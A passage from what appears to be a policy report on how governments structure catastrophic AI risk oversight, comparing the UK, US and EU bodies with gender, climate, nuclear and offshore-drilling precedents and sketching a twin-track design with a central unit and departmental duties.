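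The EU's AI Act doesn't ring-fence the safety unit. It gives the powers to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office, but it doesn't specify staffing or spending. A future commissioner could obey the law and still move testers to programmes that help European companies adopt AI. The multitask argument implies there will be pressure to do this, because those programmes produce results a politician can announce. But companies must by law submit safety documents and incident reports, and someone in the office has to read them, so the work is harder to abandon than that of a body whose only task is testing models it chooses.

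### Why the three bodies diverged

Britain's institute grew while the American one shrank, although they started in the same month with nearly the same design. Both were teams of scientists without powers or a statute, and both relied on the same companies to volunteer their models. Legal design therefore doesn't explain the difference, most of which came later, from four sources.

The most obvious reason is political. Trump's administration regarded its predecessor's AI policy as an obstacle to innovation, and the centre was a product of that policy. In Britain, Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham all kept the institute, despite a change of party. Some of this is luck, because a single hostile leader can damage a body that rests on an executive decision, and Britain hasn't had such a leader yet.

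The difference in budget affected what the two bodies could do. An institute with eight times the money can run more tests and keep working after a few resignations. Its staff can also tell departments and companies things they didn't know, which gives them a reason to listen. A tiny team has to choose between tasks, and losing its director can stop its work.

The third source of the contrast is the work done elsewhere in government. The American effort is larger than the centre's $10 million budget, because the nuclear security agency and the National Security Agency also assess models. Britain has security agencies too, but it gave its institute the main responsibility for this work. The two governments therefore differ partly in whether they spread the work or concentrate it, and not only in how much they care about it. But classified tests don't help the public or Congress judge a model,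 so the other American agencies don't make up for the centre's lack of public reporting.

Most of the leading AI companies are American, and an administration that wants them to win a race with China has an economic reason to be wary of unwelcome findings about their products. Britain and the EU have less to lose, although London is home to Google DeepMind and France to Mistral, whose interests the French government defended when the EU was drafting the Act. But a government that hosts the companies also has more power over them. Lutnick's export-control letter covered every foreign national, so by its terms it would apply to British government testers without a licence. The UK institute's access to the most advanced models therefore depends on American officials as well as American companies.

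Deference to industry can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI asked for the centre to have more money. A company might prefer one competent federal tester to fifty state regulators. It might also welcome a respected body that can approve its models but can't forbid them.

### What three cases can show

The three bodies differ in at least four large ways, so nobody can work out how much each difference contributed to their outcomes. The EU's statute might keep its office effective, but so might its different political climate, its smaller number of domestic AI companies, or its permanent civil service, which changes little after elections.

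The US centre's legal position barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but its output collapsed when the politics around it changed. Creating a unit by executive decision and funding it through a yearly allocation is therefore not enough to protect it from a government with other priorities. The British institute has the same weak protection but has done well with ministers' support. These two cases suggest that the strength of such a body depends largely on its government's interest in it.

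Whether a law would have saved the American centre is harder to judge. Lewis's findings on older agencies suggest that a law would have lowered the risk of abolition, but the centre wasn't abolished. The EU's experience hints at how a law might affect a slower decline. In November 2025, under pressure from companies and several governments, the Commission proposed to delay some of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Because those rules were in a law, the Commission had to publish its proposal and seek the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. The US centre's reports stopped without any such step, and Congress had to ask for an explanation afterwards.

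How each body treats unwelcome findings would be a better test than its budget or legal form. The UK institute passed one such test in October, when it published its account of the July incident with Mythos 5. It had no legal duty to publish, and the account embarrassed both a major AI company and the institute itself. The institute has not yet published anything that embarrasses the Prime Minister. The US centre has for now stopped publishing findings of either kind. The EU's office must disclose which models it considers risky but can keep most of what it learns about them confidential.

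## How far the gender and climate lessons apply to catastrophic AI risk

Most of the evidence that shared duties get neglected over time comes from gender equality and climate policy, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. Organisations that shared responsibility for those goals without enough money, specialists or penalties tended to gradually neglect them or relabel existing work. If catastrophic AI risk resembles those goals in the ways that led to these failures, governments that share responsibility for it in the same way should expect similar results.

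A similarity between AI risk and the older goals strengthens the argument only if it helps explain why those goals faded. All three goals have had international summits and national strategies, for instance, but that is no reason to expect the same outcome. The differences could make the older record either too pessimistic or too optimistic a guide, depending on whether AI risk is easier or harder to mainstream than gender equality.

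| Feature | Gender equality | Climate | Catastrophic AI risk | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the problem | People and institutions everywhere | Billions of emitters | A few developers; many possible misusers | A dedicated unit for developers, shared duties for misuse |
| Departments that must act | All | Many, especially energy, transport and farming | Few for development, many for defences | Both |
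| Measuring progress | Some counts, such as school enrolment | Tonnes of emissions | Test results, but no count of disasters avoided | A dedicated unit |
| Expertise | Ordinary staff can learn much of it | Mixed | Scarce and expensive | A dedicated unit, with exceptions |
| Opposition | Scattered, often inside the agency | Organised industries | A few very rich companies | Unclear |
| Secrecy | Little | Little | Trade secrets and classified tests | A dedicated unit, but one that is hard to check |
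| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Months | A dedicated unit |

### Comparing the three goals

Gender inequality arises in almost every workplace and household, and greenhouse gases come from billions of vehicles, boilers and farm animals. No single unit could supervise all of them, which was a good reason to involve every department. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, and a hundred specialists could know them all well. But anyone with access to a model can try to misuse it, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. A single watchdog therefore makes much more sense for the building of models than for their use.

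The number of departments that must act depends on the same distinction. One regulator could in principle check how companies train and contain their models, but hospitals, laboratories and power companies need their own defences against misuse and answer to different departments. The work already crosses several fields at the top of the US government. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection, would lead the task force. Still, unlike gender mainstreaming, AI risk doesn't require every ministry to rethink everything it does.

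Progress is easier to measure in climate policy than in AI risk, because scientists can estimate emissions. The EU greatly overstated its climate spending, but anyone could still check whether emissions had fallen. AI risk has no equivalent figure. A test can establish that a model helps a novice make a toxin, but nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. In the multitask model of incentives, a task this hard to measure gets a weak reward, so a shared duty to prevent AI catastrophe should fare worse than a shared duty to cut emissions.

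The clearest difference from gender equality is the expertise required. A road engineer can learn the basics of gender analysis on a course, though aid agencies often failed to provide one. Testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities takes people whom AI companies also want to hire. If Britain divided the hundred or so technical staff of its AI institute among 20 departments, each would get about five, which is probably too few to test models for weapons knowledge, hacking and loss of control. A body like the US nuclear security agency is an exception, because its specialists can judge a model's answers in their field.

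Gender policies mostly met scattered resistance inside the agencies, whereas climate policy faces organised opposition from industry. AI companies are fewer and could organise more easily than either group. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Donald Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. The donations alone are not evidence of what the donors got in return. The companies also do not always oppose oversight. OpenAI, for example, has asked for a stronger US centre.

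It is hard to say which arrangement is more exposed to this kind of pressure. A lobbyist has to win over only one body when a dedicated unit holds all the responsibility, and several departments when they share it, though each department can give way quietly. Public attention would help a unit more, because people can rally around a named body. Some of that attention already exists, since 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

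Evaluators of gender policies struggled because agencies kept poor records, but much of the important information about AI is deliberately kept secret, either to protect a company's methods or because it would help someone build a weapon. A small unit with security clearances can handle such material more easily than 20 departments. But secrecy also weakens protections that worked for older goals. Outside auditors could recalculate the EU's climate spending, but they couldn't check a classified test in the same way. A hospital regulator also can't act on a warning it isn't allowed to read, so a unit that works in secret is more likely to become isolated.

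The timetables used for gender and climate policy look very slow for AI. The EU sets its climate share for seven years at a time, and evaluators often reached gender policies a decade after they began. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new models three days after their release and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. An official who learns about AI from an annual course will often be working from out-of-date information. Neglect also does its damage sooner with AI. If a gender policy fades within five years, a later government can try to restore it, but five years of neglecting AI risk could cover most of the period in which AI becomes dangerous.

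Some of the rows overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. Fast change, for example, matters partly because expertise is scarce. It is more useful to ask which causes of the older failures would still apply to AI risk. Longwe blamed the evaporation of gender policies on the personal threat they posed to officials. That cause mostly would not apply, because few officials, other than those whose job is to promote the AI industry, would lose anything if their government prevented an AI catastrophe.

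The other main cause was that staff with too many priorities neglected the one nobody checked. This applies to AI too, and most of the differences in the table make it worse, because results are harder to see and fewer people can judge them. The analogy therefore gives good reason to expect that departments without AI specialists will neglect loss of control. It gives much less reason to doubt that they can defend their computers against AI-assisted hackers, which is an extension of work they already do.

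### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power and offshore drilling are closer to AI in one respect, because in each a limited number of companies operate a hazardous technology. The United States has twice broken up an agency that both promoted and regulated such an industry, so there is some evidence about what separating the two roles achieves.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging the industry and for protecting the public. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory role, a growing number of critics during the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies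 should promote and regulate it.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated nuclear power, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and their habits changed slowly. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and retained some of the AEC's promotional outlook. After the accident the NRC tightened its requirements for training and control rooms, and the industry founded an institute to evaluate its own plants. The accident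 probably changed safety practice more than splitting up the AEC had.

Separation did not rule out capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had corroded a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

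Many people in the industry have the opposite complaint, that an agency with no stake in nuclear power's success is too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. This is a small step back towards a regulator that also considers growth, though not a return to the AEC. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are so rare, and so much else has changed, that we can't attribute much of this record to the split.

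### How the Interior Department split its offshore regulator

In 1982 the Interior Department put leasing, safety and revenue collection into one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to fix problems caused by separation. Until then, two bureaus had shared responsibility for offshore drilling, and they duplicated some work, neglected other work and fought over jurisdiction. One of them also collected oil and gas revenue as a secondary task, while evasion and theft cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

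On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service already had a bad reputation. Investigators had found its employees accepting lavish gifts from companies and attending industry events with cocaine and sex (Center for Public Integrity, 2018). About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide what he called the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). By October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue.

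Carrigan doubted that combining regulation with other functions had alone caused the trouble. He found that regulators with other functions perform worse, using the White House budget office's ratings of how well 144 agencies' programmes met their goals. These regulators averaged 47.9, while all other agencies averaged 56.9. But their regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes, 49.0 against 48.2, so they were not obviously sacrificing regulation. Staff confusion about priorities also explained only about 14% of the gap between these regulators and other agencies.

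The MMS didn't fit the claim that collecting revenue had corrupted safety regulation. Its revenue staff worked in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, with different skills from the regulators and computer systems that were not fully connected to theirs. If anything, the regulators hindered revenue collection by not passing on revised production reports. Leasing and safety were much closer, since the same regional offices evaluated tracts, sold leases and inspected rigs. A conflict between those two is more plausible, but they were also harder to separate.

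In its early years the separate safety bureau did not perform much better. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 the bureau had given its environmental staff their own line to headquarters, so that managers focused on production couldn't override them. In 2015 it removed this internal ring-fence by putting them back under regional directors, and auditors couldn't find the reason in its planning documents.

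Over the next few years, the bureau carried out the auditors' recommendations, and 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* describes a later review in which it met all of GAO's criteria for the restructuring. The strongest support for the split comes from the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), which counted a regulator focused only on safety among the important reforms since 2010. World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023) reports that the same study found considerable improvement across most of the industry, but also uneven progress and critical gaps. The government had also required companies to adopt safety management systems, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the separate regulator.

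Later evidence also suggests that the bureau deferred to industry. E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill* cites a Politico report that the bureau granted more than 1,700 waivers from a major new rule on well control in the rule's first 20 months. Some of those waivers may have been justified, since a detailed rule won't suit every well. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (January 2024) found that the bureau rarely fined companies that missed deadlines for dismantling old wells and platforms, and that its citations were essentially warnings.

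The Gulf has not had another spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but this is weak evidence that splitting up the MMS made drilling safer. The MMS had one such disaster in 28 years. If the annual risk had stayed at one in 28, the chance of going the next 15 years without another would have been about 58%. A government that split its AI regulator to prevent a catastrophe would have the same difficulty telling whether the change had worked.

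In 2026 the Interior Department reversed the split, arguing that one agency would coordinate better and duplicate less, with no change to the legal protections (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The administration also wanted much more drilling, and a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Former investigators of the old system had warned that the merger could weaken oversight. The new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced his departure within weeks. He was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), which had cemented the well that blew out in 2010. His move shows how close the regulator and the industry remained,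 though it does not prove that the company had influenced his decisions.

Burgum could merge the bureaus by order because Salazar had separated them by order. Congress split the AEC by law, and that division has lasted more than 50 years. The two cases fit Lewis's finding that agencies with a basis in law last longer, but they are too few to establish a rule, and nuclear power also had less political momentum behind it than oil.

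For AI, both cases support separating the people who test models from the people who promote the industry. Separation would probably sacrifice less shared expertise than it did in offshore drilling, where inspecting rigs and leasing the seabed draw on the same geological knowledge. Testing a model for weapons knowledge has little in common with attracting data centres. The EU AI Office, which runs programmes to spread AI and also enforces the AI Act, could give up its promotional work without losing much that its testers need.

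Neither case suggests that separation would be enough. The NRC and the offshore safety bureau had legal powers over companies but still deferred to them at times. The British and American institutes have no such powers and need companies to volunteer their models. With so few developers, one company's refusal could prevent an institute from testing some of the world's most capable systems. That gives companies influence over the institutes even if no official is trying to promote the industry.

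### Safety teams inside AI companies

AI companies have faced the same choice internally. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left, OpenAI dissolved it and spread its work across its research groups. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The White House accord of September 2026 calls for dedicated teams instead. Each company should have an internal team that checks whether its safety controls work and whether staff fix the problems found, alongside an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor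 model safety’*, reported that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had agreed to form these teams by 31 December, though the pledges are voluntary.

This is weak evidence about governments. A company can dissolve a team without a law, a vote or a public explanation, so its teams may be far less secure than a ministry's. OpenAI's team also lost its leaders just before the company dispersed it, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the dispersal did. Outsiders can't see how much safety work continued in the other groups. The accord shows what six companies were willing to promise, but the teams have no record yet. Even a good record would not answer the main question for governments, because a company's safety team can take a problem to executives who control every part of the company, while an AI institute has to persuade departments with their own ministers, budgets and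 legal powers.

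## Combining a dedicated unit with duties on every department

In the twin-track approach, a government sets up a dedicated unit whose main job is to pursue a particular goal and also gives every department a duty to pursue that goal in its own work. The approach is meant to make departments listen to the unit even though it can't give them orders. Setting up the unit without the duty is only ring-fencing, and having a part-time committee oversee the duty instead of a dedicated unit is only mainstreaming.

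Most experience of the approach comes from gender equality policy. The UN's 1995 conference in Beijing described the ideal women's office as a "central policy-coordinating unit" that supports mainstreaming across government, and many such offices also run their own programmes. *Institutional Mechanisms as Critical Actors for Gender Equality* (Mazur, 2023) surveys these offices in 42 countries for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It also cites EU research from the same year, which found that the gender body's mandate was too broad in 19 member states, that nine bodies had fewer than ten people working on gender equality, and that most governments did not consistently use the tools for mainstreaming despite a formal duty to do it. Many governments therefore formally have both tracks but still suffer from isolation and policy evaporation.

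### Which parts to protect and which to share

The five parts of a ring-fence offer a way to divide the work, because each has one version that belongs in the central unit and another that departments need.

| Part | Protect in the central unit | Share with departments |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The scarce experts who can test AI systems | Named staff in each department with relevant powers |
| Mandate | A task set in law, with a right to see plans before ministers decide | A duty in law, with one senior official answerable for it |
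| Money | A budget fixed for several years | Salaries for the named staff; departments pay for their own defences |
| Reporting line | A head who reports to the head of government and may write to parliament | Staff who report to their own department's chief official |
| Duty to publish | A yearly report on every department | A written reply to that report |

Expertise is the hardest part to share among departments because so few people can test AI systems, while spending on defences is the easiest. If the central unit paid to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hackers, hospital managers could reasonably treat the problem as the unit's responsibility, just as Swedish embassy staff left gender issues to specialists.

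A government that can't protect every feature of a dedicated unit should probably protect its reporting line first. Mazur cites an earlier finding by her research network that the most powerful and best-funded women's agencies weren't necessarily the most successful. Closeness to power mattered more, as did the leaders' links to the women's movement and alliances with left-wing parties. But a unit also needs a minimum of secure funding, which the White House pandemic office never had.

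### The three-lines model

In 2021 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a twin-track system for all the extreme risks Britain faces, including engineered pandemics, failures of the electricity grid and AI that escapes human control. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, borrowed the structure from banks and other companies. It works like this:

1. Eight risk units, with 24 posts between them, sit inside departments and manage the risks day to day. Their staff belong fully to the department.
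2. A chief risk officer, with an office of ten others, assigns each risk to a minister, checks that the department's plan is adequate and holds the minister to account for it.
3. An independent institute with 13 staff audits the system and sends its recommendations to the chief risk officer, whose office carries them out.

The chief risk officer would report both to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to a committee chaired by the head of the institute. If the Cabinet Secretary lost interest, the officer could still raise concerns with the committee.

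Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year. Of this, £4.12 million would pay for the three lines, and £4.14 million would let the chief risk officer make the first changes. Of the second sum, £2.19 million would go to AI, mostly to hire six experts to track the technology's progress and to create 16 AI posts across government. Computing power for safety research would cost extra.

The AI unit would have had three people, two of them mainly coordinating with others. They could have noticed that no department had a plan for a dangerous model, but they couldn't have tested such a model. That limitation mattered in 2021, when Britain had no AI institute, but matters much less now that it has one. Ord's proposal also put the unit in the business department, alongside colleagues courting the AI industry, so its independence would have depended heavily on the chief risk officer.

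The government has not adopted the model, but it could add the missing middle line to its existing bodies. No British official can currently assign a particular AI risk to a minister and then check what the minister did about it. The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to play a similar role for emergencies.

Ord called the three lines best practice in industry, but banks have had a mixed experience with them. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" (quoted in Rhizome, 2019). It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making deals. Ten years later, *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, still listed disputed accountability, siloed knowledge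 and excessive duplication among the difficulties.

Status would be a problem in Ord's version too. He insisted that the chief risk officer be very senior, but the head of the AI unit would have earned about £59,000 and had to challenge far more senior officials. The chief risk officer would need to back the units in nearly every serious dispute.

### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain already runs a twin-track system for climate change. Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, it works in four steps:

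1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a limit on the country's total emissions over a five-year period, called a carbon budget.
2. The government proposes a limit and Parliament votes on it, which makes it law.
3. The government publishes a plan for meeting the budget.
4. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must answer in writing.

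The committee can't give orders. Its chief executive told MPs that the committee exists to supply sound evidence for decisions that are partly political. The budgets bind the government as a whole, so the committee's power comes from its right to say publicly when the government is about to break its own law.

According to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), the UK met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and is well on track for the fourth. Emissions are 50% below their 1990 level. The Climate Change Act doesn't account for all of this reduction, because almost half of the cut since 2008 came from electricity generation, where coal was in decline and renewable power was growing. Industrial emissions fell in 2025 largely because blast furnaces at a Welsh steelworks had closed.

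The committee's audits may be the most useful part of the system to copy. It judges how believable the government's plans are, as well as what has already happened. For the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target, it found:

- credible plans for 44%;
- plans with some risks for 15%;
- plans with significant risks for 19%;
- insufficient plans for 4%;
- no plans at all for the remaining 17%.

Four years before the deadline, this list already shows that the policies reflect the 2030 goal less strongly than the promise did. Evaluators of gender policies usually discovered such gaps a decade late.

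The Act also covers adaptation, which has gone much worse. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025) called the country's preparations "inadequate" and its planning "piecemeal and disjointed". BBC News' *Government not taking climate seriously* reported that none of the 46 areas the committee assessed was making good progress and only three had good plans. Most scores were the same as in 2023, so publishing low scores had changed little.

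Adaptation comes under the same Act as emissions, with much the same watchdog and the same duty on ministers to reply, but it has no equivalent of the carbon budgets. The Climate Change Committee made better objectives and targets its first recommendation. The comparison isn't enough to conclude that binding targets made the difference, because adaptation involves millions of homes, hospitals and farms, whereas much of the cut in emissions came from a limited number of power stations. The government also cared less about adaptation from the start. Hodgkin and Rutter, in *The Climate Change Committee analysis is clear*, point out that ministers opposed giving the committee any role in adaptation when Parliament debated the Act, and that members who work on adaptation still earn less than those who work on emissions.

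Catastrophic AI risk looks more like climate adaptation than like emissions, because it can't be measured in a unit such as tonnes of carbon. A government could still set targets for preparation, such as requiring every hospital to practise working without its AI systems once a year. Another tool that would transfer well is Hodgkin and Rutter's proposal to make adaptation a core responsibility of each department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, with auditors and MPs following up.

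The Act's success has also made it a political target. In June 2026 MPs comfortably approved the seventh carbon budget, but the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). In October 2025 the Conservatives had promised to repeal the Act if they won a majority (Ward, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, 2025). Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, put repeal on the Commons timetable for 2 September (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). A law with binding limits gives opponents something to campaign against, though they would have to win an election and a vote to remove it.

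### The Welsh future-generations law

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires the Welsh government, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, without harming people in the future. The "ways of working" it requires include thinking long term and trying to prevent problems. A Future Generations Commissioner advises and reviews the bodies, and the Auditor General examines how they set their objectives.

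The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. A body under review must supply evidence and reply to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Commissioners had used the power only twice by March 2026, and Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) is a third use. A former commissioner, Sophie Howe, said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action.

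The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the law after ten years. Its report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), found good practice in places but little change across the whole system. The Auditor General thought the Act was influencing planning and daily decisions, but he also found public bodies that had given it little or no explicit consideration. Witnesses added that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision, so its effect could be larger or smaller than it looks.

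Public bodies mostly met their duties to plan and report, but hardly anyone used the reports. The association of Welsh councils told the committee that people often ignored them. The Vale of Glamorgan Council calculated that local partnerships spend nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan. The seven goals are so broad that a body can connect almost any project to one of them, which makes failure hard to define. Reducing catastrophic AI risk is a narrower goal, so a duty to pursue it could be more precise.

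The commissioner's office is also weak. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that it was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion a year with a budget of £1.6 million. The office reviews Welsh ministers, who also set its budget. A change in accounting rules stopped it from saving money for expensive reviews.

Witnesses disagreed about giving the commissioner more power. Many complained that the Act was too hard to enforce, while health and environmental bodies feared that sanctions would replace cooperation with mere compliance. The committee recommended letting the commissioner start legal challenges and having the Welsh parliament, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the post. The commissioner would still be far weaker than Israel's former commissioner, whose power to delay laws contributed to the post's abolition.

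### Two proposals to enlarge the US centre

The US centre has neither a law behind it nor much money, and two proposals would give it both. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo written in 2025, calls its version "CAISI+". It would have:

- $67–155 million a year, about seven to fifteen times the current amount, after $155–275 million to set it up;
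- 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to hold companies' models without foreign spies stealing them;
- a director who is by law the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and who can call emergency meetings of senior security officials;
- a five-year authorisation, a yearly report to Congress and an independent review by its audit office in the third year.

The centre's direct line to the president would be the best protection against isolation in any of these designs. The memo is much weaker on departmental duties. It provides for coordination with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, but would not oblige any of them to act on a warning. The five-year term would make Congress review the centre regularly, but it would also let a hostile Congress end the centre by doing nothing, so the memo proposes making the core work permanent later.

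OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* came out on 2 June 2026, the same day as Trump's order dividing AI security work among departments, and comes closer to a twin-track approach. Under its proposals, Congress would make the centre permanent, and the centre's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. Security and scientific agencies would have to lend the centre people and data. Federal agencies could use advanced AI systems only if they had been through a recognised safety evaluation, and a wider plan would cover public health, cyber-security and infrastructure.

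Once the centre had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI would be subject to these rules, and several of them suit it. It would keep the final decision on every release, and the federal rules would override state laws on the same risks. The deadline also suits OpenAI and is the most worrying of these rules, because Congress could weaken the testing just by underfunding the centre. But the plan would burden OpenAI too, by replacing today's voluntary testing with compulsory tests and adding yearly outside audits and embarrassing publications. A government could keep most of the design and change the deadline, for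 example by allowing one extension when early results look dangerous.

### An example with 40 posts

Suppose a country of 20 million people has no leading AI company and can pay for 40 posts on catastrophic AI risk. It relies on larger countries' institutes for most tests of new models, and needs its own experts mainly to judge how those models behave in its hospitals, power grid and armed forces. It could divide the posts like this:

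| Place | Posts | Work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central unit | 22 | 10 test AI systems, 5 write opinions, 4 handle incidents, 3 lead and run the office | Prime minister, with a right to write to parliament |
| Seven departments | 14 | Two in each: one senior policy official, one technical specialist | The department's chief official |
| National audit office | 4 | Check the unit and the departments | Parliament |

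The seven departments with the most relevant powers are health, energy, the interior, defence, finance, trade, and the ministry that buys the government's software. The others need only name a contact and state once a year where they use AI. Ord put half of his 48 posts in departments, but he was covering eight areas of risk, several of which departments already understood. People who can test AI are scarcer, so this country keeps more than half of its staff together.

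Two people in a department can cover for each other and are harder to overlook than one junior focal point. Their department manages them, so colleagues see them as insiders. But the central unit controls the money for their salaries, and the department loses the posts if it moves them to other work. The department's chief official, rather than the pair, is responsible for the duty, which makes it harder for everyone else to leave the subject to the specialists.

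Ministers need the unit's written opinion before they:

- buy or renew an AI system that can act without human approval in health care, energy, water, payments, policing or defence;
- relax a rule on dangerous pathogens, laboratory orders of DNA or the security of critical computer systems;
- sign an agreement that gives an AI developer public money, data or land;
- approve the national plan for AI emergencies.

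The unit has 15 working days to give its opinion, or 24 hours in an emergency. It can extend the deadline once if it finds signs of serious danger. A minister can reject the opinion but must publish the reasons within a month, or give them to a parliamentary committee if they are secret.

The list has to be short because the unit has few staff. If the five opinion writers each work 200 days a year and spend half that time on opinions, they have 500 days in total. At eight days per opinion, they can write about 62 a year, or roughly nine for each of the seven departments. If every purchase of software with an AI feature needed an opinion, the unit would either miss most deadlines or start copying old opinions.

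At Ord's average of about £86,000 a post, including office costs, the 40 posts would cost £3.4 million a year at 2021 prices. Good testers cost more, and if the ten testers cost £250,000 each, the total rises to about £5.1 million, plus computing.

### Early signs of evaporation and isolation

The audit office can look for trouble with figures that it collects from staff lists, calendars and case files, without asking departments to rate themselves. These thresholds suit the 40-post example:

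| Sign | Threshold | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts in departments that are empty or doing other work | 4 of 14 for three months | Evaporation |
| Promised actions more than a year overdue | One in three | Evaporation |
| Planned measures that have both money and a named owner | Under half | Evaporation |
| Requests for an opinion that arrive after the minister has decided | One in ten | Isolation |
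| Unfavourable opinions that ministers reject | More than half in a year | Isolation |
| Decisions that changed because of an opinion | None in a year | Isolation |
| Time since the unit's head last met the prime minister | Six months | Isolation |
| Delay to the unit's yearly report | Three months | Either |

No study has established these numbers, though some have a basis in arithmetic, and a government should adjust them after a year or two. If ordinary turnover leaves each specialist post empty 10% of the time, at least three of the 14 will be empty about 16% of the time, so a threshold of three would cause many false alarms. At least four will be empty only about 4% of the time, and four empty posts for three months would be rarer still.

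Past cases offer a rough check on other thresholds. British officials had not fully acted on most lessons from their 2016 pandemic exercise when Covid-19 arrived, so the threshold for overdue actions would have given a warning years earlier. The US centre's missing reports would have crossed the last threshold in 2026. Credible plans for Britain's 2030 climate target, at 44%, would fail a similar test.

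A crossed threshold is a reason to investigate. Ministers might reject most unfavourable opinions because the unit is too cautious, and a year without changed decisions might mean that departments have learned to avoid bad proposals. Staff will also adjust their behaviour to any measure they know is being tracked. A department could satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose by asking for an opinion a day before the minister decides. The auditors therefore need to read a sample of cases, including decisions that never reached the unit.

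Someone must also be required to respond. In this country, when a warning sign crosses its threshold, the auditors write to a parliamentary committee, and the department's chief official has to appear before the committee within a month. The low scores for British adaptation policy suggest that a warning may achieve little without a hearing or a penalty.

### Box-ticking, blurred blame and cost

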